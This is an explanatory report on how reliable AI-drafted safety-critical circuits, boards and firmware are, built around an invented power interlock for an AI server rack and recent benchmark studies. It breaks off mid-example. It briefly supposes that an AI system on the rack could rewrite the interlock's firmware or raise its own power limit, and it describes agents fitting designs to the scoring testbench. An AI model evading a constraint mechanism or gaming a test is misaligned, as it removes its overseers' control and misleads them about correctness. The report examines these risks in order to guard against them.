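# Trusting safety-critical circuits, firmware and specifications drafted with AI

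## What do engineers draft with AI, and when is an error safety-critical?

Engineers design electronic systems in stages. They write down what a device must do, describe a circuit that does it, write the program that runs on the circuit, test the result and send it to a factory. AI models can now produce the first draft at nearly every stage. Most of these models are large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of text and code and generate new text on request. An agent is such a model connected to tools, so it can write a file, run a simulator on it, read the errors and revise the file without a person typing each step.

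An artifact is any engineering product that others rely on, such as a requirement, a schematic, a circuit description, a program, a test or a proof. It is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, serious damage or the loss of a needed safeguard. Because this depends on consequences, a mistaken line of code that is only a nuisance in a status light can be a hazard in a brake controller.

Language models fit awkwardly into safety-critical engineering. *AI for Aerospace* (2026), by the Aerospace Technology Institute and the consultancy Capgemini, says many modern AI systems are designed to be "mostly right, most of the time", with no guarantee for any single output. Engineers use them anyway because the savings are large. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) examines possible uses throughout the engineering life of safety-critical systems and concludes that language models bring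 substantial benefits, but also substantial development risk where safeguards are missing. It warns about both over-reliance and engineers who reject the tools without good reason.

Some safety-critical hardware and software is meant to limit, monitor or stop an AI system. Such a device or program is called a constraint mechanism. The most direct example is a power cutoff. A chip might also check that its current use is permitted, for example by refusing to run at full speed without a valid licence, and monitoring firmware might log what a processor is doing and report it to an outside party. Several proposals would put such checks into AI chips. Failures in these mechanisms tend to go unnoticed. Users complain when a server produces wrong results, but a rack with a broken cutoff keeps running, just as it would if the cutoff worked and hadn't been triggered.

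### One product, from requirement to factory

An invented interlock shows how the stages fit together. An interlock is a device that allows something to run only while stated conditions hold, and this one guards a rack of AI servers. Its requirement is a single sentence:

> Cut power to the rack when no valid signed permission message has arrived for 500 ms, or when rack power exceeds the authorised limit, unless service mode is on.

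An authority outside the rack sends the permission message several times a second. Each message carries the authorised power limit, a sequence number that reveals replays of old messages, and a digital signature, which is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Technicians use a key to turn on service mode for load tests, when the rack may draw more than its limit. The engineers intend service mode to suspend only the power limit. The rack should still shut off without permission, even in service mode.

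Engineers first turn a requirement into a specification, which states what the device must do. It is written in ordinary language or in a formal language that a machine can check. AI models already draft at this level in certified work. *How Artificial Intelligence (AI) Is Transforming Lynx into an AI-Native Company*, an undated post by Thompson, a vice president of the avionics software supplier Lynx, lists high-level and low-level requirements among the things the company's engineers develop with AI help.

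Suppose an engineer asks a model to turn the interlock's requirement into logic. Let T mean that 500 ms have passed since the last valid message, P mean that power is over the limit, and S mean that service mode is on. The model writes the first line below, but the engineers meant the second.

- Drafted: cut = (T or P) and not S
- Intended: cut = T or (P and not S)

The English sentence allows both readings. The formulas differ in two of the eight combinations of T, P and S, those where permission has lapsed while service mode is on. Under the drafted version, anyone with the key can run the rack indefinitely without permission.

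Engineers write digital circuits as code at register-transfer level (RTL), usually in Verilog or VHDL, and software then turns that code into a chip layout. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into seven phases: architectural specification, RTL design, functional verification, logic synthesis (converting the code into logic gates), place and route (positioning gates and wires on the silicon), physical verification, and preparation for fabrication. AI-written Verilog is used mainly in the first three. The paper also lists how this code differs from ordinary software: the parts of a circuit all operate at once, signals must arrive within strict time windows, and the design has to fit limits on area and power. A model trained mostly on sequential programs can write code that looks correct but gets the concurrency wrong.

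The interlock's chip contains a timer driven by a 1 MHz clock, so 500 ms is 500,000 ticks. Whenever the firmware accepts a message, it raises a wire named `valid` for one tick, which resets the timer to zero. If the timer reaches 500,000, the chip releases a relay and the rack loses power. A plausible draft holds the timer at zero for as long as `valid` is high, whereas a careful designer would reset it only when `valid` goes from low to high. Both versions behave the same in normal operation. But if the firmware crashes with `valid` stuck high, the drafted timer never starts counting, and the rack stays on without permission.

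The chip sits on a board with a power sensor, a relay and connectors. Engineers lay out the board from a schematic, a drawing of the parts and their connections. There is less evidence of AI use in board design. *AI in Defense*, by the connector maker Molex, reports that 54% of surveyed aerospace and defence design engineers use AI tools frequently. They use public tools for routine code and approved design software with built-in AI for harder jobs such as signal integrity analysis, which checks that signals cross the board undistorted.

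Firmware is software that runs on a device's processor and controls its hardware directly. The interlock's firmware receives each message, checks the sequence number and the signature, and raises `valid` if both checks pass. Suppose the signature library returns 1 for a good signature, 0 for a bad one, and −1 when it cannot process the message, and the drafted code accepts any result except 0. The code accepts genuine messages and rejects forged ones, so it passes the obvious tests. But it also accepts −1, so a stream of suitably malformed messages keeps the rack powered.

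Engineers also use AI to draft many of their tests, including testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit and check its outputs. Thompson describes Lynx engineers using AI to create unit tests and to draft software from structured requirements. According to Thompson, AI cuts the time needed for first drafts of requirements, tests and documentation from days to hours. People at Lynx still review the results and remain accountable for them.

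Some AI-drafted documents are used on the factory floor. Capgemini Research Institute's *Realizing augmented engineering* (2026) describes Anduril, a defence manufacturer that uses AI to write assembly instructions and has cut the writing time from 12 hours to 90 minutes. For the interlock, an instruction might tell the worker to fit a bypass wire across the relay for a factory test but omit the step that removes it. The rack would then have no cutoff, even if every earlier artifact were free of errors.

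### What a check can miss

Verification means checking that an artifact meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification describes the right thing. The bracket error in the interlock is in the specification, so a circuit that implements the drafted formula exactly will pass verification, and could even be mathematically proven to match it, while the device lacks the protection its owners wanted. With the stuck timer and the mishandled −1, the specification is right and the artifact departs from it, so better verification could find these errors.

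A human or automated checker can make a false acceptance, passing a faulty artifact, or a false rejection, rejecting a correct one. For the interlock, a false acceptance is clearly worse, but false rejections are also a problem because reviewers who see repeated false alarms may stop reading them.

If the model that misread the requirement also writes the testbench, the testbench will probably check that the rack stays on in service mode. The circuit keeps it on, so the test will pass. Engineers call this a common-cause error, one mistake that defeats several supposedly separate checks. The traditional defence is independence, which means having someone other than the author verify the work. It is unclear whether a second AI model counts as independent, because the two models may share training data and therefore misread the requirement in the same way.

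Civil aviation has formalized these ideas. Design assurance is the planned work and records that give confidence that development errors have been found and removed. A part's design assurance level sets how much of this work it needs, from level A, where failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where failure would have no effect on safety. Tool qualification means showing that engineers can rely on a tool whose output they will not fully check. An AI model that drafts RTL is a tool in this sense, but an unusual one because it may produce different output for the same request on different days.

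### Errors in silicon and errors in firmware

Whether an error can be repaired also depends on the stage at which it is missed. A factory makes a chip by printing its pattern onto silicon through a set of masks. If the interlock's timer is wrong in the masks, it is wrong in every chip made from them. The designers can correct the RTL, pay for new masks and manufacture again, which is called a respin, but chips already installed have to be replaced.

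Respins are normal for custom chips. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026), based on a survey by the design-software maker and Wilson Research Group, found that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips had first silicon good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The study's author, Harry Foster, does not blame any single cause, and the figures do not link the fall to AI drafting. They do show how often errors get past checking, which already takes about half of project time, according to the same study. A respin before launch costs money and takes months, but in a safety-critical chip the greater danger is an error that nobody notices before launch.

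Firmware is usually stored in rewritable memory, so the maker can correct the −1 mistake with an update. But some start-up code is fixed in the chip, some devices have no connection for receiving updates, and a fault in the update routine can block the repair. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) falls between firmware and a fixed circuit. It is a chip whose logic engineers can reload after manufacture, so they could repair an interlock built on one, including its circuit.

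Rewritable firmware is a mixed benefit for a constraint mechanism. If the owner can rewrite the interlock's firmware, so can an intruder who obtains the owner's access, and conceivably so can an AI system running on the rack that the interlock guards. Designers may therefore choose to fix the most important logic permanently in silicon, but then they can't correct a drafting error there.

### How common AI drafting is

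The chip industry is furthest along in adopting AI. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of its 604 survey participants use AI or machine learning in verification beyond trials. The leading uses are debugging, writing testbenches and tests, and analysing which behaviours the tests have covered. Only 9.0% say AI is broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey question counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods along with language models, so the share using language models is likely lower than 82.8%.

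Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all major makers of chip-design software, now offer AI agents with varying claims of autonomy (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). Cadence has announced one that generates RTL (Design & Reuse, *Cadence Expands ChipStack AI Super Agent with a New Agent*). Synopsys has seven specialised agents due for general release by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Tim Costa, a vice president at Nvidia, which sells the hardware these tools run on, told reporters in July that AI was turning from a productivity tool into "foundational engineering infrastructure" (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*).

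The best figures for embedded systems, meaning computers built into other equipment, come from late 2025. Cox (2025), in *New RunSafe Security Report*, describes a survey by the security company RunSafe of more than 200 people in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Of the respondents, 80.5% used AI tools in development and 83.5% had put AI-generated code into production systems, according to Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality*. The most common use was testing and validation, at 28%, ahead of code generation at 19%, and Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* adds that engineers were putting AI-suggested code into firmware. The survey counts respondents, so it cannot show how much of the code is AI-written or whether any of it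 is part of a safety function.

Aerospace is adopting AI more slowly. Capgemini Research Institute surveyed 200 aerospace and defence organisations in April and May 2026 and found that 61% were still at experimental or single-task use of AI in engineering. It found that 17% had AI coordinating whole workflows or integrated from end to end, and 8% had agents in use across most functions. The survey also found that 15% had no formally defined way to decide which activities people perform and which they automate. Lynx, which works to the most demanding assurance level, is well ahead of that average. Thompson says more than 75% of its engineering staff use AI.

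Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell AI tools, advice about them or protection against them, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. It is more believable that engineers commonly let AI draft individual artifacts but rarely hand it the whole flow, because that pattern recurs in surveys with different sponsors. As for the quality of the drafts, the best agent scored 16.6% on a deliberately difficult chip-design benchmark that Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released in October 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

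## How often are AI-drafted circuits wrong?

Scores for AI-drafted circuits vary widely between benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatically scored answers. The best agent scored 16.6% on the Nvidia and ChipAgents benchmark, near the bottom of the range. On an older set of small exercises, good models write a correct circuit about nine times in ten at the first attempt, and an agent that can run a simulator completes the whole set. Scores depend on how large the circuits are, what tools the model has and how much the scoring covers, so a claim that AI writes "90% correct" circuits means little without those details.

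### Small circuits at the first attempt

Much of the research builds on VerilogEval, a set of 156 exercises that Nvidia researchers published in 2023. For each exercise, the model receives an English description and a list of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and writes the Verilog. A testbench then checks the circuit.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, gave the exercises to 17 models, ten times each. The models had no compiler or simulator and no chance to revise, so the results describe raw first drafts. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a pass@1 (the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt) of 90.8%. The study sorts the failed attempts into four classes:

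- A syntax error breaks the grammar of the language, as when a block has no closing keyword.
- A semantic error is grammatical but breaks a rule of circuit description. For example, a clocked block may assign a value to an output that the code never declared as a register. The design tools reject this too.
- A solvable functional error compiles and then fails the testbench, but the same model passes on at least one of its other attempts at the problem.
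- An unsolvable functional error also compiles and fails, and none of the model's ten attempts at the problem passes.

One example of a solvable functional error occurs in a decimal counter, which should count from 0 to 9 and start again. The model's version returns to 0 when the count is 10 or more. Because a clocked circuit computes its next value from its current one, this counter reaches 10 and stays there for one clock cycle before it resets. The correct condition is that the count equals 9. The seriousness of the error depends on what the counter is used for. In the interlock's timer it would add a microsecond to a limit of half a second, but a counter that steps through ten temperature sensors would select an eleventh that doesn't exist.

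Such errors can be hard to spot by reading the design. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which found that AI reviewers rarely miss bugs but often reject correct circuits, includes a design that stores the number 20 in a four-bit constant. Four bits can't hold a number above 15, so the constant becomes 4, which is already the code for a different state. The circuit gives the wrong output in 352 of 1,215 comparisons.

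Errors that stop a file compiling are the least worrying for safety, since nobody can build a circuit from a file that doesn't compile. The table separates drafts that fail to compile from drafts that compile but are wrong. Its last column is calculated from the error rates Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Did not compile | Compiled, failed the tests | Passed | Wrong, as a share of drafts that compiled |
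|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7% | 6.4% | 90.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.3% | 7.7% | 89.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9% | 4.8% | 86.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8% | 16.6% | 81.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.4% | 6.2% | 64.4% | 8.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro has by far the lowest pass@1 of the five models because so many of its drafts don't compile. Among drafts that do compile, though, Gemini's are wrong about half as often as GPT-5.4's. An engineer who chose GPT-5.4 over Gemini for its higher pass@1 would therefore get more silent errors.

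Opus 4.6 failed some problems in all ten attempts, and these "unsolvable" errors make up 4.2% of its attempts. Asking the same model for more drafts and keeping the most common version is therefore unlikely to remove them. Ten attempts is few, though, and Liu and colleagues note that the model might solve some of these problems with more. They also found that different models tend to fail on different problems.

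Extra training on Verilog mostly removes the errors that a compiler would have caught. The study compares a general model of 32 billion parameters with ScaleRTL, a version with further training on Verilog. Attempts that failed to compile fell from 35.7% to 3.0%, and pass@1 rose from 49.0% to 75.0%. But attempts that compiled and then failed the testbench also rose, from 15.3% to 22.0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded another model for passing tests had a similar effect, raising its pass@1 from 64.5% to 71.8% and its functional failures from 13.1% to 16.6%.

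Liu and colleagues conclude that these techniques "merely teach models to compile", which seems too strong. When more drafts compile, more of them can fail at the next stage. The share of compiled drafts that were wrong was almost the same for the general model and ScaleRTL (24% and 23%), and for a pair of smaller models it fell from 67% to 30%. A model that is weak in Verilog will often produce files that don't compile, which gives the engineer a reason to be careful. The practical worry is that training removes this warning, because nearly every draft then looks finished.

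Error rates also vary by type of circuit. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at arithmetic circuits such as adders, but only 71.7% of attempts at what the study calls sequential logic, which includes memory cells, edge detectors and clock dividers. Opus 4.6 passed 95.6% of attempts at state machines, which step through a fixed set of states, and GPT-5.4 passed 68.1%. The interlock is made mostly of such parts, and its stuck-timer fault comes from a missing edge detector.

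### With a simulator in the loop

Engineers don't send first drafts to a factory, and an agent can also test and revise its work. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriRefine, an agent system that does some of its checking before it writes any Verilog. It first turns the English description into a record of how each signal resets, whether a clock drives it and what makes it change. Each entry about a signal's behaviour must quote the sentence that justifies it. The system checks this record for gaps and contradictions, writes the code, and simulates it with a testbench generated separately from the same description. If the simulation fails, the system decides whether the record or the code is at fault and revises accordingly.

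With Claude Sonnet 4.6, VeriRefine passed 98.1% of the second version of VerilogEval and 94.0% of RTLLM, another set of circuit-writing tasks. When the same model wrote Verilog directly, it passed 85.3% and 64.0%.

Kong and colleagues argue that most failures come from misunderstanding the description, and they illustrate this with a pulse detector. The circuit should raise its output in the last tick of each pulse, when its input has gone from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The description includes an example in which the input 01010 gives the output 00101. Both models they tried wrote a circuit that raises the output one tick late. Older results with GPT-4 also suggest that the wording matters. GPT-4 passed 60% of VerilogEval's problems when the descriptions closely followed the structure of the finished code, but 43.5% when people had described what the same circuits should do.

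*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HORIZON, an agent running on GPT-5.3, scored 100% on VerilogEval, RTLLM, a mixed set called ChipBench, and nine categories of CVDP, a larger Nvidia benchmark meant to resemble real design work. In each round, HORIZON edits the design files, runs an evaluator and keeps the new version if it passes. After the first round, it had passed 86.2% of VerilogEval, 20.0% of ChipBench and 3.2% of CVDP's code-completion tasks. The code-completion tasks took 82 rounds to finish.

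The evaluator in that loop is the benchmark's own test, so the agent revises its work against the test that scores it. The result shows that an agent can keep revising until it passes a given test, which is very useful to anyone who has a good test, but it is weak evidence that the circuits are right in ways the test doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues are careful about this, and call the benchmarks "controlled proxies for a much broader engineering problem". *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026), which covers the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, uses a stricter arrangement that keeps the official testbench out of the agents' reach until the end. The agents see only the public specification, their own tests and the output of local tools. VeriRefine also generates its own testbench, so its 98.1% is a better guide than HORIZON's 100% to what an engineer might get on a new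 small circuit.

### Faults in the benchmarks

When scores are this high, faults in the benchmark can cause much of the remaining failure. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) audited VerilogEval, RTLLM and part of ChipBench and found that 26 problems, about one in nine, had defects that affect the verdict. Some descriptions leave a behaviour unspecified or contradict themselves, but the testbench accepts only one reading.

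The pulse detector is on that list. Kong and colleagues attribute the late output to the model misreading the problem, because the worked example settles the timing, whereas the audit classifies the problem itself as ambiguous. Both views have some merit, but either way the engineer gets a circuit that responds one tick late. Real specifications contain many ambiguous sentences, so removing every ambiguous problem from a benchmark would also make it less like real engineering work.

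Defective problems can also raise scores. An agent that sees the official testbench can fit its design to the testbench, even where that conflicts with the description. In the audit's comparison, an agent called ACE-RTL passed 209 of 210 sound problems and also 15 of 21 defective ones, which an engineer who followed the written description could well have failed.

*GateTruth* (2026) checks benchmarks by mutation testing, in which auditors plant a small fault in a correct design and check whether the testbench detects it. One reference design, a divider, failed its own testbench before the auditors changed anything. The testbench for a clock generator reported 20 failures, but it reads the clock at the same instant that the design switches it. Verilog doesn't define which happens first, so a different simulator might report no failures.

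VerilogEval probably has faults of this kind. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on it, and all of them failed the same six problems. They attribute these failures to complex reasoning about timing or unusual specifications, but one of the six is "Create 8 D flip-flops", a very basic task that requires only eight one-bit memory cells. A fault in the problem or its testbench seems more likely than all 17 models being unable to write a flip-flop. If all six problems are faulty, excluding them raises Opus 4.6's score from 90.8% to 94.4% on the remaining 150. Its score for sequential logic would also rise, since the flip-flop problem is one of only 23 in that category.

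*RTL-BenchMT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names overfitting as the other main weakness of these benchmarks, alongside flawed problems. Published problems and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat a solution it could not have worked out. Nvidia withholds CVDP's reference solutions for this reason. According to *GateTruth*, outsiders therefore cannot audit CVDP by mutation, which requires a correct design to plant faults in.

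The scores on small circuits could be several points too high or too low, so differences of two or three points between models aren't worth much attention.

### Larger designs

The drop is far bigger on larger designs. *CorrectRTL* (2026) describes a method that breaks the instructions into parts and has the model correct its own code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method passes 91.3% of VerilogEval. On ScaleBench, a set of more complex designs, it raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate from 20.5% to 49.0% and DeepSeek-V3's from 13.5% to 30.0%. Even with the method, about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's drafts on ScaleBench are wrong.

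*GRADE-RTL* (2026) gave nine models ten designs typical of small connected devices, with up to three rounds of refinement. The designs they solved least often include AES-128, a standard encryption method, and SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of a message. Most digital signature schemes begin by computing such a fingerprint, so the interlock's designers would need this sort of circuit if they moved the signature check from firmware into silicon to protect it from tampering. The study also found that some files compile but lack part of the circuit.

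Some of the drop is arithmetic. Suppose a chip has 20 modules and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is *p*²⁰, which is about 15% at Opus 4.6's 90.8% and about 68% at VeriRefine's 98.1%. Errors aren't actually independent, since a model that misreads one kind of instruction will probably misread it everywhere. The calculation also leaves out faults in the way modules connect, which no test of a single module can find.

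Most of the models in these studies date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones will probably do better on the same problems. But the benchmark on which the best agent scored 16.6% came out only in October, so large designs are still difficult for AI.

### Circuits that work but lack protection

All the scores so far count a circuit as correct if it does what its description says. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines what the description leaves out. Its benchmark, SecRTL-Gen, has 392 tasks, built from 98 designs in real open-source chips, each in four languages. Every task has one testbench for function and another for security. Three engineers independently reviewed each case.

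The descriptions specify what a circuit should do and deliberately omit how it should protect itself. For example, a block that encrypts messages stores a secret key in a register, produces the encrypted message and signals that it has finished. If the key is still in the register when another program uses the block, that program may be able to read it. A safe design overwrites every stored secret before it signals completion, and does the same when an operation fails or is cancelled. It also keeps leftover values off the output pins. These protections don't change the encrypted message, so a circuit without them passes every functional test.

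Yang, Hu and their co-authors tested five models: GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Mimo-v2.5-Pro. Given only the functional description, the models passed the functional tests in 73–79% of cases and the security tests in 14–35%. MiniMax-M3 had the highest functional score, 79.4%, but passed only 20.1% of the security tests, so a higher functional score did not mean better security. On average, 76.3% of drafts passed the functional tests and only 19.0% passed both kinds of test, which means about three in four of the working circuits failed the security tests.

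The models arguably did what they were told, and an engineer given only the same text might well leave out the same protections. But *Unsaid, Unsafe?* argues that engineers usually have other documents to consult, and that real projects do keep this information elsewhere. In OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, 28 blocks list a total of 283 security measures in separate configuration files, and none of the measures appears only in the functional description. So the low scores reflect both the model and the common habit of giving it only the functional text, and the habit is easier to change.

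The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. In one, the model had to write a security analysis before the code. In the other, it also received the name and official description of the relevant weakness from a public catalogue. They then built a system called RTL-Obliger, which writes a working draft first, uses fixed rules to find missing protections and has the model add them as small edits. These are the averages across the five models:

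| What the model received | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional description only | 76.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |
| Instruction to analyse security first | 63.4% | 54.2% | 45.6% |
| Name and description of the weakness | 60.1% | 59.4% | 50.2% |
| RTL-Obliger | 71.9% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

When a prompt tells a model to think about security, the share of drafts that pass both tests more than doubles, but some circuits that would otherwise have worked break. Naming the weakness helps a little more, but an engineer starting a new design usually won't know which weakness to name. RTL-Obliger preserves more of the circuits' function, probably because it edits a finished draft instead of asking for everything at once. Nearly four in ten of its circuits still fail at least one test.

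The models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The results in the first row are therefore probably worse than an engineer would get from the same models with reasoning switched on. The gain from a written security analysis also suggests this. But the benchmark covers only five families of weakness, all observable at the circuit's inputs and outputs, and passing its tests doesn't prove that a design is secure. HardSecBench, an earlier benchmark of 924 synthetic tasks, also found circuits that pass functional checks but fail security ones.

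The hardware description language also makes a large difference. GPT-5.6-Luna passed the functional tests in 92.5% of Verilog cases but only 65.5% of VHDL cases. Neither an average across languages nor a benchmark that uses only Verilog would show this gap.

The interlock would face the same problem. Its description might say that a register stores the authorised power limit and that the chip compares this limit with the power sensor's reading. An engineer would assume that only the interlock's firmware may write to that register. If the model leaves out that restriction, software on the AI servers might be able to raise its own limit, and every test of the comparison would still pass.

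### Circuit boards

Circuit boards are harder to test than small digital circuits, which a simulator can run and compare with a reference. A board designer picks real parts from many manufacturers and connects their pins, and two very different boards can both be right. Zou, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *PCBSchemaGen* that a reference answer for each task usually doesn't exist. SPICE, the standard simulator for analogue circuits, takes the list of connections as given and works with idealised parts, so it cannot check whether the designer chose a suitable part or matched the pins of the real package.

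Qiu, Xiao and Pan (2026) nevertheless tried to score complete schematics with *HWE-Bench*. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name, cited in *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), has agents repair bugs in existing hardware designs.) The researchers collected 300 board projects from open-source sites, along with 2,914 datasheets for the parts. A model divides each project into modules, chooses parts for each module, connects them and then joins the modules into one schematic. A program checks the connections against rules the researchers wrote for that project, and the schematic then goes through a SPICE simulation.

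Across six models, the average pass rate was 71.84% for the connection rules and 58.65% for the simulation. But everything on a board has to be right at once, and by that standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 8.15%. GPT-5.2 scored 6.58%, and the other four scored between 4% and 6%. The arithmetic is similar for chips with many modules.

The models did well on pins with familiar names, such as the data and clock lines of common connections. They did badly on pins that can serve several purposes, sometimes assigning one pin two incompatible functions. They also did badly on parts with several ground pins, leaving some unconnected. In one case, a model assigned the same transistor terminal to different places in two modules because nothing made it keep track of the whole board.

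The true success rate may be somewhat higher than 8.15%. Qiu and colleagues admit that no single rule can describe every valid design, so their checks may reject some boards that would work. But the true rate would be high enough to rely on only if the checks had rejected a great many working boards.

*PCBSchemaGen* gives the model a checker that needs no reference answer. The checker applies fixed rules in five layers: basic electrical rules, the role of each pin, standard sub-circuits, the overall arrangement of the circuit, and power supply. When a draft fails, the checker reports which pin or rule is at fault, and the model can revise up to three times. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0% of 62 tasks that the researchers wrote and 79.3% of 165 that they took from open-source schematics.

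Most of that success depends on the help the models received. Across 11 models, the average score on the first set of tasks rose from 39.2% with a single attempt to 65.6% with revisions. The system also gave the models information about each part's pins, extracted from datasheets. When the researchers withheld this information from Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, its score on the hard tasks fell from 47.1% to 2.0%. For boards, an engineer may gain more from supplying good part data and precise error messages than from switching to a stronger model.

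The two sets of results are hard to compare directly. *HWE-Bench* requires the whole board to pass a simulation, while the checker in *PCBSchemaGen* checks only structure, and its verdicts determine the score. To test the checker, Zou and colleagues had senior engineers judge 300 schematics without seeing its verdicts. Its false-acceptance rate was 6.7%, and its false-rejection rate was 2.7%. Allowing for the false acceptances lowers GPT-5.4's score from 94.0% to 87.3%. An ordinary electrical rule check, which most board-design software offers, would have passed 10 to 13 percentage points more of the drafts than the full checker did.

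A structural check can also miss a hazard that depends on what the board is for. The interlock's relay should have to be energised for the rack to run, so that the rack shuts off if the interlock loses power. A draft might instead energise the relay to shut the rack off. Both versions obey the electrical rules, and both shut the rack off in a normal simulation. But in the second version, if a fuse blows on the interlock board, the rack keeps running and the interlock can't shut it off.

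The step after the schematic is routing, which means drawing the copper traces that join the parts. Design software can automatically check every trace against the manufacturing rules, and a single violation stops fabrication. Even with such a clear test, *PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning-based methods generally lag behind conventional routing programs. The paper's own trained agent beat the conventional routers on small real boards but trailed the strongest one on larger boards. Boards with hundreds of connections remain an open problem for AI agents.

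### How often people get it right

People make plenty of errors too. In the Siemens EDA survey, 5% of custom chips had first silicon that was good enough for production, which is lower than nearly every AI score above. This doesn't show that engineers are worse than language models, because a pass@1 score measures one unchecked draft of one small module, while the first-silicon figure measures whole chips, with perhaps hundreds of modules each, after a long period of checking. The chips can also fail because of faults in timing, power and analogue behaviour, which a small module's testbench doesn't cover.

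In a fair comparison, engineers would write the same modules once each, without running a simulator. They would surely make mistakes, and the best models would quite possibly make fewer. An AI draft that is wrong one time in ten isn't alarming if it goes through the same checks as a human draft. The danger is that a team that saves time on the draft spends less time on the checks too, or that AI drafts contain new kinds of errors that the checks weren't designed to catch.

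There is a little evidence about what kinds of errors models make. In *EstRTL*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined circuits that four older models had written for VerilogEval, and judged that 49% of the errors were obvious ones that a human hardware engineer would be very unlikely to make. This is the researchers' opinion, since they did not test any engineers, and newer models make fewer errors overall. In one example, the description asks for the inverse of *b* in the upper half of the output and the inverse of *a* in the lower half, and the model swaps the two. In another, the description asks for a reset that waits for the clock, and the model writes one that acts immediately.

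Many of these errors involve only one or two lines of an otherwise correct circuit. The swapped halves compile, and a testbench that used equal values for *a* and *b* would pass them.

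## How often does AI-written firmware fail on the device?

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 598 firmware-writing tasks. The programs compiled in 99.7% of attempts, but 19.9% of the compiled programs then failed on emulated hardware. A compiler checks that firmware obeys the rules of its programming language, but it has no description of the sensors, relays and wires around the processor, so it can't check that the program operates them correctly.

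### Why firmware that compiles can fail

Firmware controls a device largely by writing numbers into registers, where each bit switches some function on or off. If the datasheet lists bit 2 as the one that starts a sensor and the program sets bit 3 instead, the code is still valid C, but the sensor never starts.

The interlock's firmware could also invert a pin's polarity, so that `valid` stays high and drops for one tick per message instead of staying low and rising for one tick. This mistake disables the cutoff if the circuit uses the drafted timer, which stays at zero while `valid` is high, but does no harm with the careful timer, which resets only when `valid` rises. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the firmware alone whether the mistake is dangerous.

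Scaling is another common source of error. The permission message gives the power limit in watts, but the chip compares it with raw sensor readings, so the firmware has to convert the limit to the sensor's scale. If its conversion factor is twice what it should be, the rack can draw twice its authorised power. Firmware can also produce the right result too slowly. Checking a digital signature may take a small processor hundreds of milliseconds, and if it takes more than 500, the rack shuts down even though genuine messages keep arriving.

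Races are the hardest errors to reproduce because they depend on exact timing. As soon as the hardware signals an event, the processor suspends its current work and runs a routine called an interrupt handler. *Automatic Detection, Validation and Repair of Race Conditions in Interrupt-Driven Embedded Software* (2023) defines a race as a handler interrupting a program just after the program has accessed shared memory, and then changing that memory. Suppose the interlock's handler copies each incoming message into a buffer. The main program checks the message's signature, then reads the power limit from the same buffer. If another message arrives between those steps, the program takes its limit from a message whose signature it never checked. The gap may last only a microsecond, so ordinary testing will probably miss it, but an attacker can send messages repeatedly to try to hit it.

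### Testing on emulated hardware

An emulator imitates a processor in software closely enough to run the same compiled file an engineer would load onto a real board. EmbedGym connects emulators of four processors to a circuit simulator, virtual networks, and software models of 41 parts, such as sensors and displays. Its 598 tasks come from 117 specifications, most of which are repeated on six combinations of processor and programming framework.

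Each task has a hidden sequence of timed inputs and checks. For example, a sequence might set a temperature sensor to 31 °C, press a button after one second, and check after two seconds that the display shows 31 and the alarm light is on. A program passes only if every check succeeds.

The researchers gave the agents three levels of access. At the lowest level, an agent could only compile its code. At the middle level, it could also run the program and read its printed text. At the highest level, it could change sensor readings, press buttons, and inspect pins and displays while the program ran. Each model attempted every task once at each level, for a total of 14,352 attempts.

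The agents passed 79.9% of tasks with only a compiler, 80.8% when they could read logs, and 89.1% when they could test actively. One task shows why logs help so little. The firmware must switch an optical sensor between ultraviolet and ambient-light modes every second and print both readings. The agent's first draft writes the wrong control bit, so the sensor never enters ultraviolet mode and the ultraviolet reading is always zero.

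1. With only a compiler, the agent sees no errors and submits the faulty program.
2. With logs, the agent runs the program and reads an ultraviolet value of 0 and an ambient value of 45,000. Indoors, a working sensor would also read zero ultraviolet, so the agent concludes that its code is fine.
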